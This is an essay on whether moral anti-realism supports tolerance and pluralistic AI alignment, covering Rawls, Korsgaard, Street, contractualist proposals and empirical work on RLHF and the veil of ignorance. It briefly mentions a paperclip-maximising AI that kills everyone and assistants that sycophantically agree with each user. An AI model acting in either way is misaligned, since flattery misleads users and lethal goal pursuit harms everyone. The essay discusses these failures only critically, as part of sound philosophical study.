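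It is also not the only value that most of its supporters hold. One of the paper's examples of order through coercion is the federal enforcement of school desegregation after the Supreme Court's 1954 decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*. In the short term, the enforcement caused more open conflict than leaving segregated schools alone would have done. Someone who approves of it anyway, as I expect the paper's authors do, cares about justice as well as about keeping the peace. The paper also lists the upholding of caste hierarchies among the world's conceptions of fairness, which recalls Julian Steward's question to the anthropologists about whether their tolerance extended to caste. (How far a pluralist system should accommodate intolerant communities is a large question of its own.)

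Published replies to the paper are hard to find, but Cosmos Institute's *The case for bounded pluralism* offers a clear alternative. It also allows for many kinds of liberalism, with different values and conceptions of freedom, but requires every version to treat freedom as having some objective moral value. Rorty was not a liberal by this test, which seems a serious drawback of the definition, since he supported nearly everything that liberals support.

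### Tolerance as one's own value

Joe Carlsmith also treats tolerance as something we value rather than deduce. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) starts from a standard thought experiment about an AI, nicknamed Clippy, that wants only to make paperclips and kills everyone to get the raw materials. He thinks decent people differ from Clippy not only in what they want to make, but also in giving some weight to what other agents want, simply because those agents want it.

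Carlsmith considers one argument from anti-realism to tolerance. Someone who dislikes imposing "their own arbitrary, contingent will" on the world might try to satisfy everybody's preferences equally, and feel that this restores the objectivity that anti-realism took away. Carlsmith understands the attraction but thinks the idea fails, mainly because it would count sadists' preferences too. Niceness, as he understands it, means giving other people's preferences some weight without adopting them all.

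Carlsmith illustrates this with a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who fill their gardens and warehouses with paperclips. A liberal has no more quarrel with them than with stamp collectors or Mormons. He then supposes that the sect comes to control most of the future's resources by entirely fair means. Everyone else keeps a large and secure space of their own, but most of the reachable universe becomes paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste. Even so, he thinks that competing with the sect for unclaimed resources is very different from fighting an invader, and that disliking its values would not justify using force against it. He says this kind of liberalism takes a stand and is not a fully "neutral arbiter".

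Carlsmith's next essay in the series answers an argument that anti-realism leads to tyranny rather than tolerance. C. S. Lewis claimed in *The Abolition of Man* that without a belief in objective value, anyone who shapes the values of future generations is a tyrant. Carlsmith, whose best guess is that anti-realism is true, replies that anti-realists can oppose brainwashing as firmly as anyone. He would welcome a thought experiment designed to change his moral views, but would not want somebody to change them by adjusting his brain, even though both would work by physical causes. He also argues that realism would not make brainwashing acceptable, since the true values might well forbid forcing people to hold them. He grants that anti-realists find it harder to explain what separates moral argument from conditioning, but he doubts that the choice between realism and anti-realism makes much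 difference to the norms for influencing other people's values.

Carlsmith is less of an ironist than Rorty. He thinks some kind of moral realism might be true, and he wants humanity to be in a position to notice if it is. His difference from Leibo and colleagues matters more for AI design. They argue for accommodating different outlooks mainly because ignoring them breeds resistance and instability, so their argument, like the case for neutrality based on peace, gives little reason to accommodate groups too weak to cause trouble. Carlsmith's niceness protects those groups too, because it doesn't depend on what they could do to us. He extends it to AI systems that might deserve moral concern, and argues that having different values from ours would not by itself justify denying them a say in a society we share. A developer who agrees with him has a reason to respect a small religious minority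 among its users even if their complaints would never affect its business.

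## Constructivism and fair procedures

A developer who shares Carlsmith's niceness respects minorities because she already values doing so. Constructivism seems to give her a further reason to use a fair procedure to choose an AI system's values. If correct moral principles are those that a proper procedure would yield, a fair procedure makes the answer correct as well as settling the argument. A jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, because the facts of the crime don't depend on the trial. A constructivist denies that morality has independent facts like these for a procedure to get wrong.

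Constructivism leads more directly than any other anti-realist theory to C's demand for a fair procedure. But a constructivist who knew the results of the right procedure would have a reason to build them into an AI system and no obvious reason to stay neutral about them.

### Rawls's original position

John Rawls gave constructivism its best-known form. In *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (1980), a set of three lectures, he presented the theory of justice from his 1971 book as one example of it. The procedure runs as follows:

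- Each member of a society has a representative, and the representatives must agree on principles of justice for its main institutions.
- A "veil of ignorance" hides from them the class, race, sex, talents and religion of the people they represent. They know only general facts, such as how economies work.
- Each wants the best terms for the person they represent and takes no interest in how the others fare. They compare terms by looking at goods that are useful in almost any life, such as liberties, opportunities and income.
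- Nobody can favour a group without knowing who belongs to it, so they all reason from the same position and choose the same principles.
- Whatever they choose in this "original position" is what justice requires.

Rawls thought the representatives would choose two principles, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, a paper on Rawlsian AI ethics, quotes in full. The first principle gives everyone equal basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. The first takes priority, so a government may not restrict freedom of religion to raise incomes. A representative would not agree to that trade, because the client might belong to a persecuted sect.

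Two everyday procedures show what is unusual about the last step. When one child cuts a cake and the other picks first, the procedure is good because it tends to produce equal slices, which a parent could check with a ruler. When friends make fair bets all evening, there is no separate standard for who should end up with the money, and any outcome is fair because the bets were. Rawls wanted justice to work like the bets. In *Rawls on Kantian Constructivism*, Jezzi (2016) quotes his remark that "there are no moral facts" apart from the procedure of construction.

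This sounds like P1, but an anti-realist can't easily cite Rawls in support of it. Jezzi points out that Rawls said in the same lectures that he was explaining constructivism, not defending it. Rawls also preferred to call the principles "most reasonable for us" rather than true, and later presented his theory as neutral about metaethics. Jezzi still thinks the lectures make the most sense if they involve moral truths that depend on what people would agree to.

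### A meeting that never takes place

The original position is hypothetical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that the representatives all have the same information and motives, so they make a choice rather than negotiate. One person can therefore work through the whole procedure alone.

This matters a great deal for C, because procedural pluralism requires a real procedure and this kind of constructivism supports only an imaginary one. If Rawls's procedure determines the correct principles for an AI assistant, a company could hire a good philosopher to work them out without consulting any users. Users in a real assembly would know their own age, health and religion. Their vote on assisted dying might be a good way to share power, but it would not be the procedure that makes principles correct.

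Some philosophers in the same broad tradition, including Jürgen Habermas, favour actual discourse with the people affected. According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), Habermas distinguished solitary reasoning, which addresses nobody in particular, from argument addressed to the people affected, who can contest it. A developer who agrees with him has a reason to consult users, but she has to defend the idea that they are entitled to answer back, which does not follow from P1.

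### Who chooses the procedure?

Rawls's veil of ignorance hides a person's race and religion but not the fact that slavery makes people miserable, presumably because race and religion should not earn anyone better terms. Someone who thought that the faithful deserve more than unbelievers would design a different veil. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, a review of research on deliberate ignorance, says that people behind Rawls's veil know only what they share as "free and equal moral persons". The procedure assumes that they are equal, so it can't also show that they are.

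Smaller choices in designing a procedure can also change its result. The economist John Harsanyi, like Rawls, imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he had them assume an equal chance of being anyone. If they must choose between a society in which half the people have 100 units of welfare and half have 10, and one in which half have 60 and half have 20, Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first, because its average is 55 rather than 40. Rawls's representatives, who have no probabilities, prefer the second, because its worst-off members have twice as much. Neither result can settle what is just until someone says which set of instructions is right.

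Constructivists therefore face a dilemma. If they choose a procedure for moral reasons, those reasons come before the procedure and don't get their authority from it. If they choose it without moral reasons, its results may not be fair. (Using another procedure to make the choice only raises the same question about that one.)

Restricted constructivists start from a few moral claims, such as that people are free and equal, and construct the rest. Rawls is one of them. In a 1982 contribution to the Tanner Lectures, he grounded the basic liberties and their priority in a conception of citizens as free and equal. This is a respectable way to do ethics, since "people are equal" is vague and the original position turns it into principles that a legislature could use. But a realist can do the same thing, and a theocrat who denies that believers and heretics are equals has no reason to begin the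 construction. Schwartz and Velasco report that some critics consider constructivism a first-order ethical theory rather than a metaethical one, which seems right for the restricted kind.

Thoroughgoing constructivists try to start with no moral claims and derive what is correct from the standpoint of anyone who values anything. Christine Korsgaard and Sharon Street both attempt this but disagree about how much morality can be derived this way.

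### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Korsgaard follows Kant in thinking that moral obligations come from what it takes to act at all. Her argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) is roughly this:

- People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons.
- They find reasons in their "practical identities", the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as nurse, parent or Catholic.
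- A person can give up almost any one of these identities, but without any she would have no reason to do one thing rather than another.
- She needs them because she is human, that is, a creature who acts on reasons. So in treating any of them as important, she implicitly values her own humanity.
- Reasons are public, in the sense that people can share them as they share the meanings of words. So she must value other people's humanity as well.

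If this argument works, it resolves the dilemma, because it starts from a claim that is not moral and shows that anyone who acts is committed to respecting everyone else. An executive deciding what an AI assistant may tell a dying patient would therefore have that commitment too.

The last step looks weakest. A chess player understands why his opponent wants to take his queen, but this gives him no reason to help. A torturer might also understand why his victim values her humanity without coming to value it himself. Korsgaard replies that we can't normally hear someone cry "Stop!" as mere noise, because we already hear it as a reason to stop. That may be true of most people, but a defender of morality has to worry about the people for whom it isn't true.

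David Enoch objects to the whole strategy in his 2006 article "Agency, Shmagency". He supposes that certain aims are built into agency, as the aim of checkmate is built into chess. Someone could still say that she doesn't care whether she counts as an agent and is content to be a "shmagent", who does much what agents do but without those aims. To show that she ought to care, Korsgaard would need a reason for being an agent, and that reason couldn't come from agency itself.

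Luca Ferrero and others answer that nobody can quit agency as they can quit a chess club. Even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is a way of looking for reasons, so the questioner is already exercising agency. Enoch replied in "Shmagency Revisited", a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011), that being unable to escape something doesn't give it authority. This seems a fair reply, since a prisoner whose guards force him to play chess every day may still have no reason to want to win.

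Even if Korsgaard's theory is right, it is an odd foundation for the tolerance argument. It implies that everyone must respect humanity, whatever their culture or religion teaches, and that outlooks that deny this are mistaken. A company could then justify tolerance to users who reject it, but it would have to give up the claim that no outlook is privileged.

### Street's ideally coherent Caligula

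Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, defines constructivism by the "practical standpoint", the point of view of a creature that already values some things, and rejects the usual definition in terms of a procedure. *Constructivism about Reasons (Part 3)* (2010), a blog post on one of her earlier articles, gives the core idea as the claim that a person has a reason to do something if doing it withstands scrutiny from the perspective of that person's other judgements about reasons. For example, a smoker who wants above all to see his grandchildren grow up may think he has no reason to quit. If he has overlooked that smoking makes him less likely to live that long, he is wrong by his own standards.

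People can therefore be wrong about their reasons, although nothing independent of their values makes those reasons correct. Korsgaard thinks this kind of scrutiny leads everyone to morality. Street, who calls her own view Humean, thinks the outcome depends on the values a person starts with.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard supplied the hardest case, an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer as much as possible. His values are consistent, he knows all the relevant facts, and he reasons without error. In a 2009 article on such "ideally coherent eccentrics", Street accepts that this Caligula has most reason to torture people. The rest of us still have excellent reasons to lock him up, which come from our own values. Street also argues that anyone who fitted this description would be very unlike a human being, so our intuitions about him may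 mislead us. The real Caligula probably had other desires that his cruelty frustrated.

Suppose this Caligula owns the AI company. Under Street's theory, he has no reason to consult his users or treat them fairly, unless doing so would help him hurt them. A less extreme owner raises the same problem. A devout founder might, after careful reflection, still rank obedience to God's law above giving unbelievers a say in how her assistant discusses assisted dying. If her values are coherent and she has her facts right, she has made no mistake by Street's standard. The theory makes a fair procedure correct only for people whose values already support it, though most people's may.

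*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) argues that Street's theory is a kind of relativism and that it needs substantive assumptions about what people have reason to do. The comparison with relativism is hard to reject, at least for the tolerance argument. If the second charge is right, Street, like the restricted constructivists, has to start from some values. Neither result helps to derive fairness from P1 alone.

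### Choosing an AI's principles behind a veil

Rawls's veil might still be a good way to choose principles for AI, even if it isn't what makes them correct. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested it in five online studies with 2,508 participants and analysed the answers of 2,101.

Each participant harvested trees for a small bonus in a group of four, with fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while the others, behind the veil, found out afterwards.

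| Study | Participants | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version, with results on a chart | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with avatars | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" only | No significant effect |

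An odds ratio above 1 means that participants behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off than those who knew their field. If half of those who knew their field chose to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did. The two large studies give the most precise estimates.

To test whether people would stand by their choices, Weidinger and colleagues also gave each participant a new field after the harvest and asked which principle they would choose for another round. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field, so the same choice would be against their own interest. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil repeated it, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil did not have this effect on participants who had chosen the largest harvest and now had a poor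 field. Of these, 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others repeated their choice.

This is useful evidence about endorsement, because a company would rather train its assistant on principles that people still accept when those principles stop benefiting them. But the evidence is limited. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by standing by a principle, and studies 4 and 5 found no difference between the groups.

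The experiment also differs from Rawls's procedure, in which representatives care only about their own clients and the veil turns this self-interest into impartiality. The participants talked about fairness. In study 1, whether they mentioned it accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for their attitudes to risk. They explained their choices afterwards, so some may have been describing the option they had picked. Still, the veil seems to have worked partly by reminding people of a value they already held. The result of study 5 fits this, because its labels did not mention "the players who are most disadvantaged", but with only 235 participants the study can't rule out an effect.

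These results can't show that helping the worst-off is correct. Weidinger and colleagues say that empirical evidence cannot conclusively settle a normative question. A realist will add that people can agree on something false. A constructivist can treat the participants' choices as evidence of what is correct only after deciding that the procedure used in the experiment is the right one, and the experiment can't show that it is. The participants also had only two options. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing others, such as guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total.

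The larger problem for the tolerance argument is that the veil hid participants' positions in a field of trees, not their moral outlooks. Participants could ignore their positions because they didn't yet know them. A Catholic who helps choose an assistant's policy on assisted dying already knows what she believes, and no experimenter can make her forget it. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* quotes the researchers as saying that how to run fair and inclusive processes for choosing an AI's values is "still left open".

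### Contractualist proposals for AI

Contractualists hold that principles get their authority from an agreement that people make, or would make under suitable conditions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI as an alternative to adding up everyone's preferences. They want each AI system to follow standards that suit its social role and are negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A self-driving car would obey the rules of the road, while a general assistant would help its user without harming others. The procedure need not count every preference equally. For instance, even if most users would enjoy a system that writes copyrighted stories, the agreed standard could give copyright holders a veto.

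Their case does not rest on P1. They argue that people will probably never agree on one scale for ranking all outcomes, that no developer is likely to be impartially benevolent, and that even self-interested parties can gain from shared rules. A realist could accept all of this. The difficulty comes when they say that the standards draw their force from "fair and impartial agreement". They mention two accounts of what makes an agreement fair, and leave the choice open while leaning towards the more demanding one:

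- Everyone benefits compared with an originally fair bargaining position.
- Each person receives a justification that nobody could reasonably reject.

Both accounts need a moral judgement before the negotiation begins, the first about which starting positions are fair and the second about which objections are reasonable.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, make the bargaining more exact. They suggest that one way to define the ideal agreement is to multiply together each person's gain over not cooperating and choose the arrangement with the highest product. If two people would gain 10 and 1 under one arrangement and 5 and 4 under another, the products are 10 and 20, so the second is chosen even though its total is smaller. An arrangement that leaves somebody with no gain scores zero, so a majority can't simply ignore one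 person for the benefit of the rest.

But the result depends on what each side would have without a deal. Suppose a company and its users are dividing 100 units of benefit, and neither would get anything if talks failed. Maximizing the product of their gains gives them 50 each. If the company could get 60 on its own and the users still nothing, the same rule gives the company 80 and the users 20, because the company has less to lose if talks fail. If we think this outcome is unfair, we need a moral reason to start from a different baseline.

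Levine and colleagues note that most of their account would still hold if mutual benefit were replaced with another goal, such as finding principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, a comment on the framework, Gabriel and Franklin propose a version centred on impartial deliberation. This would make the results fairer by building a commitment to impartiality into the procedure.

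Real bargaining is slow, so Levine and colleagues would let an AI system choose between real bargaining, simulated bargaining and rules from earlier agreements, depending on the resources each requires and the accuracy needed. Simulation is much faster, but the people being simulated, such as a patient, can't correct the system if it misunderstands them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* reports that language models' simulations still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions.

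In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that AI systems should be aligned with principles produced by fair processes. They object that two common alternatives, following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system affects many parties. They also object that neither alternative adequately addresses the need to justify the system's operation to the people it affects, who may hold very different beliefs about value. Like Larmore's defence of state neutrality, their argument starts from what we owe to people who disagree with us, so it would be just as strong if one of them were objectively right.

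People can disagree about what fairness requires. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that a fair procedure respects people's claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, a dying patient should perhaps have more influence over what the assistant says about assisted dying than a healthy user who merely dislikes the subject. But an opponent of assisted dying may reply that disabled patients who fear being pressured into it have the strongest claim. The two sides would have to settle part of their moral disagreement before they could agree on how to weigh the claims.

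Kazeev and Phan, who want fixed minimum standards for any pluralism, object that a contractualist process among people with bad values may endorse those values. If most of the parties despise a small sect, they may agree on an assistant that mocks it. A contractualist can block this by requiring principles that nobody could reasonably reject, because the sect's members have good grounds for objecting. But the majority may not care about those grounds, and the procedure protects the sect only because its designers decided beforehand that the sect's objections should count.

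## The reasons given for pluralistic alignment

A contractualist who wants an AI system to take a small sect's objections seriously needs a moral reason for this, and P1 doesn't provide one. Researchers in pluralistic alignment try to build systems that serve such minorities as well as everyone else. If they rely on P1, the tolerance argument already influences how AI systems are built, and its faults matter more to their work than they otherwise would.

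Researchers on AI alignment seldom say what they take values to be. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used people's preferences as a stand-in. Pairs of readers agreed only 54% of the time about whether a paper assumed one basic value or many, so sorting this work by its philosophy takes some guesswork. Smart and colleagues also blur pluralism with relativism. They define pluralism as the view that several things are good in themselves, then add that it recognises values as "culturally relative", a combination that Berlin rejected.

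### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) presents the field's best-known framework, which defines three ways a model's answers can be pluralistic.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. If asked whether assisted dying is wrong, the model would explain that many people consider it a competent patient's own decision, others think ending a life is always wrong, and others accept it in principle but worry about the risk to disabled patients. The roadmap counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. An answer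 is "correct" if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. This definition is a tool for grading models and need not be read as a theory of truth, so a realist can use it and still deny that agreement makes an answer correct.

A steerable model answers from a particular outlook on request. It faithfully presents Catholic teaching on assisted dying to a user who asks for it, or a secular humanist's view to a user who wants that. Developers still have to decide which outlooks to offer, and a broad label such as "Catholic" can encourage stereotypes because Catholics disagree with one another.

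A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does. Suppose that 60% of a country's adults think assisted dying is acceptable, 30% think it is wrong and 10% are undecided. Asked a thousand times, the model would give those answers about 600, 300 and 100 times. This is useful to someone piloting a survey. It is much less useful to a patient who asks once, because a model that is even-handed towards the population may still take a side in every conversation. The patient has a 30% chance of hearing only that assisted dying is wrong.

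The same gap between the population and the conversation appears when an assistant agrees with whoever is talking to it. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that such an assistant reproduces the spread of opinion across all its users, although each user hears only their own view. They want the assistant to make disagreement visible and to change its position only when the user offers a reason, not when the user insists.

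### How training can narrow the spread

The roadmap also hypothesized that ordinary alignment training can shift a model's answers away from the proportions in which people give them. A language model first learns to predict text, which encourages it to give each answer about as often as people write it. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which raises the probability of answers that human raters prefer and does nothing to preserve the original proportions.

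Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers, before and after such training, with human answers to an international opinion survey and a personality questionnaire. On their measure of distance, 0 means an identical spread of answers. For one model, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The trained version was further from the human answers in 14 of the 15 comparisons. But even before training, every model was further from the Americans and from the Japanese than those two groups were from each other (0.26).

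These were early models, and the roadmap presented its results as initial evidence, but later work has mostly supported the hypothesis. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), which introduces a test of how well models represent different perspectives, cites studies in which RLHF concentrated survey answers on a few options and made co-written texts more alike. Sorensen's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), reports that current training methods also make models harder to steer. He and his colleagues developed an alternative, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), which trains a model to match many different patterns of answers across more than 90 tasks. It often did better than both the original models and the conventionally trained ones, so the narrowing is not inevitable.

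*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) explains how a slight majority among raters can become near-unanimity in a model. In a standard form of RLHF, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is larger when training ties the model less closely to its starting point. Suppose a model is equally likely to defend or condemn assisted dying, and the two answers earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. The higher-reward answer's share rises to only 52.5% if β is 1, but to 73% if β is 10 and more than 99% if β is 50. An assistant can therefore end up with an outlook that the company did not choose.

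Dierking and colleagues then tested the effects of one-sided training. For each of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, they trained separate copies of three models towards each end. The models soon favoured the trained side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the training had left out. They also became worse at answering from the opposite side when explicitly told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested outlook. Refusal explained only a small share of these failures. Further training on recognising the outlooks restored much of the lost ability and left the default view mostly in place. Companies train their models on many aims at once, so the experiment shows what one-sided training can do, but not how far the range of outlooks has narrowed in any commercial assistant.

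However, varied answers are not always a sign of pluralism. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* (Moore et al., 2024) found that fine-tuned models, like the human participants, were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights. A model that changes its verdict when a user rewords the question may just have no stable answer, and it hasn't represented two outlooks.

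### What the researchers appeal to

The roadmap gives five reasons for wanting pluralism:

- Users need to customise AI systems, within limits, so developers need to know which values a system can adopt.
- Training on average preferences treats disagreement as noise and so loses information.
- A general-purpose system needs tests on more than one objective.
- Many modern societies regard accepting competing perspectives as a value in itself.
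- AI systems should reflect human diversity, partly because exposure to different ideas improves deliberation.

The first three reasons are about making systems that work for varied users. The other two rest on first-order values that a realist can share. None of the five depends on whether any outlook is correct.

In the dissertation, Sorensen adds that many values cannot be reduced to a single one. He also calls the assumption that everybody has the same values a form of value monism, the view that there is only one basic value. This conflates diversity with value pluralism, as *VALUEFLOW* does.

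An earlier project by the same group, *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), was more careful about this. They trained a model on 218,000 values, rights and duties that GPT-4 had generated for 31,000 everyday situations. If someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, the model classifies honesty as counting against the lie and the friend's well-being as counting in its favour. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish value pluralism from relativism and decline to take a hard stance on either, but they describe pluralism as the view that "multiple correct values" can conflict, which seems closer to Berlin's view than to P1.

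*Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on inconsistent measures of fairness and other goals in AI, comes closest to stating P1. It describes the core premise of pluralistic alignment as the claim that there "isn't one 'correct' set of human values" for AI systems to adopt. This could mean that no values are objectively correct, or only that no single set suits every community. The explanation that follows favours the second reading, since it cites differences in values between cultures and individuals and the danger of spreading "systematic injustice". The concern about injustice is already a moral premise, and it supports the conclusion more than the lack of a "correct" set does.

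#### Values that no scale can rank

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) uses Berlin's pluralism to argue against any attempt to align AI by giving it a fixed statement of human values. One common method represents values with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, so that for any two outcomes either one is better or they are equally good. But a doctor may be unable to rank a law that is more merciful to patients in pain against a law that better protects disabled patients. If the laws were equally good, a tiny improvement to the first, such as a shorter application form, would make it better than the second. The doctor may still be unable to rank them after that change, and a utility function can't represent that judgement.

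Engineers can instead keep several objectives separate and discard an option only if another is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. Spizzirri replies that the system must eventually choose among the remaining options, which takes a hidden weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision every time. That is true, but the doctor has to choose too, and we don't usually conclude that the doctor's values are defective. Spizzirri argues more convincingly that a system with frozen values can't keep learning from the results, as the doctor can.

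Spizzirri adds that if moral realism were true, developers would have to estimate the moral facts, but realists disagree about what those facts are, and records of human behaviour can't show which theory is right. Constructivists would have to specify a procedure, and they disagree about which one. So the argument doesn't depend on P1. It doesn't lead to C either, because an assistant that can't rank two laws has learned nothing about how to treat people who support one of them. Spizzirri concludes instead that an AI system's values must stay open to revision.

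#### Gabriel on imposing a true theory

Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at DeepMind, gives a reason for pluralistic alignment that would hold even if developers knew the moral truth. In the Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), he says that studying what people already believe can't settle which values AI should have, since a worldwide moral consensus might be mistaken. He also thinks that even justified confidence that he had found the true moral theory wouldn't necessarily entitle him to impose it on others, particularly through a technology powerful enough to shape the world, because doing so would be a form of domination.

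Gabriel's reason is Rawls's point that free and thoughtful people go on disagreeing, so only coercion could make everyone agree. He asks how someone who already had the true moral theory should treat us if we rejected it.

Applied to P1, Väyrynen's test raises the question of whether a company that knew the moral truth could impose it. Gabriel says no, so he doesn't need P1. But a true and complete moral theory would presumably include rules about when people may impose it. If it permitted imposition, Gabriel couldn't accept the theory and still condemn the imposition. So he has to believe that the true theory forbids domination. That is a substantial moral claim, though a plausible one, and he doesn't present it as neutral. He also says that some preferences shouldn't count because they are unethical or misinformed.

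#### Who has the authority to choose

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, distinguishes first-order choices, about which values a system follows and how developers measure them, from second-order choices, about who has the authority to make the first-order ones and by what process. For example, developers make a first-order choice when they decide whether the assistant should present three views of assisted dying or five, and it is a second-order choice whether executives or users should decide that. In a talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh complained that many pluralist projects aren't based on any theory of value pluralism and don't state their assumptions about legitimacy. The risk is "value-washing", in which a company advertises a trivial amount of pluralism to hide a system built around one set of values.

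Kasirzadeh also holds that treating pluralism as a universal good contradicts pluralism. This seems too strong. "There are many genuine values" is a claim about values, not another value, so a pluralist can think that everyone should accept it. The contradiction arises only if pluralism means that no view about values is better than any other, which is closer to the vulgar relativism that Williams attacked. Kasirzadeh's other point, that there is no single correct way to implement pluralism, doesn't depend on there being a contradiction.

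LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, also treats the problem as one of authority. The paper borrows from economics the idea of a principal, someone on whose behalf an agent acts. An AI system has many principals, including its developers, users, regulators and the people it affects, and they want different things. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, instead of asking which values are correct. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most harmed by biased arrest data have the least power to correct the system. This imbalance would exist even if there were one correct morality. But the fact that a system has many principals doesn't show that each deserves a say, so LaCroix needs a moral premise about the people a system affects.

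Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, argues that a system can offer varied answers and still impose the categories in which people have to disagree. In one project on public space design, participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria such as safety and comfort. The researchers then trained an image model on majority votes between pairs of pictures. Many participants had judged a pair neutral, perhaps because the answer depended on context, but a majority vote can't record that. Similarly, a company that surveyed its users "for" and "against" assisted dying couldn't record the view of someone who thinks the real issue is the lack of hospice care. Mushkani wants the people affected to have a say over the categories as well as the answers. This is a form of procedural pluralism based on a view about what people are owed.

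### Leaving metaethics open

Some writers think developers shouldn't rely on any metaethical theory yet. Wei Dai's *reminder morality is unsolved* warns against building AI on a metaethics that is still in dispute. The warning applies equally to realists and to a company that justifies a tolerant assistant by citing P1. If P1 is false, the company has spread a philosophical mistake to all its users. Yet the company can't wait for philosophers to agree, because users are asking about assisted dying now. Developers therefore have reason to prefer policies that several metaethical theories could support and that can later be reversed.

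Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord developed the idea of a moral parliament, in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely one thinks it is to be true, and the delegates bargain over what to do. A theory with a 20% chance of being right has some influence but cannot dictate the result.

Metaethical theories fit awkwardly into such a parliament. A utilitarian delegate knows what to vote for, but an error theorist thinks nothing is right or wrong and so has no moral reason to vote either way. A delegate who represented only P1 would be in much the same position, and could vote for tolerance only if she also accepted P4. So a developer who is 60% confident in anti-realism shouldn't assume that 60% of the delegates will support C.

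Pamela Robinson, in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways for an AI system to handle moral disagreement. A moral solution applies a moral theory or principle, such as respect for patients' autonomy, and largely ignores who disagrees with it. A compromise solution takes people's views as inputs and looks for a settlement between them. An epistemic solution treats their views as evidence of the moral truth, so it might give more weight to doctors and patients who have thought hard about the question. Robinson argues that developers should choose between these solutions by comparing their moral risks. Applying a principle risks imposing a mistaken one, while a compromise risks giving weight to views that deserve none. This is more useful than asking which solution is neutral, since each can go wrong. But to compare the risks, developers have to make a moral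 judgement about how bad each mistake would be.

### If moral realism were true

Suppose that one moral outlook is objectively correct. The reasons that researchers give for pluralism would fare differently.

| Reason for pluralism | Where it appears | What happens to it if realism is true |
|---|---|---|
| No values are objectively correct | One reading of *Embracing Contradiction* | It fails |
| People go on disagreeing | *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*; Gabriel's interview; Leibo and colleagues | It survives while people reject the correct outlook |
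| No single scale can rank all values | Spizzirri; Sorensen; Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | It survives unless the correct outlook has such a scale |
| Nobody knows which outlook is correct | Wei Dai; Dale and Saad; Robinson | It survives until somebody knows |
| Developers lack the authority to decide for everyone | Kasirzadeh; Gabriel's interview; LaCroix; Mushkani | It survives if the correct outlook requires legitimate authority |
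| Varied users need varied answers | *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*; Dierking and colleagues | It survives, within moral limits |

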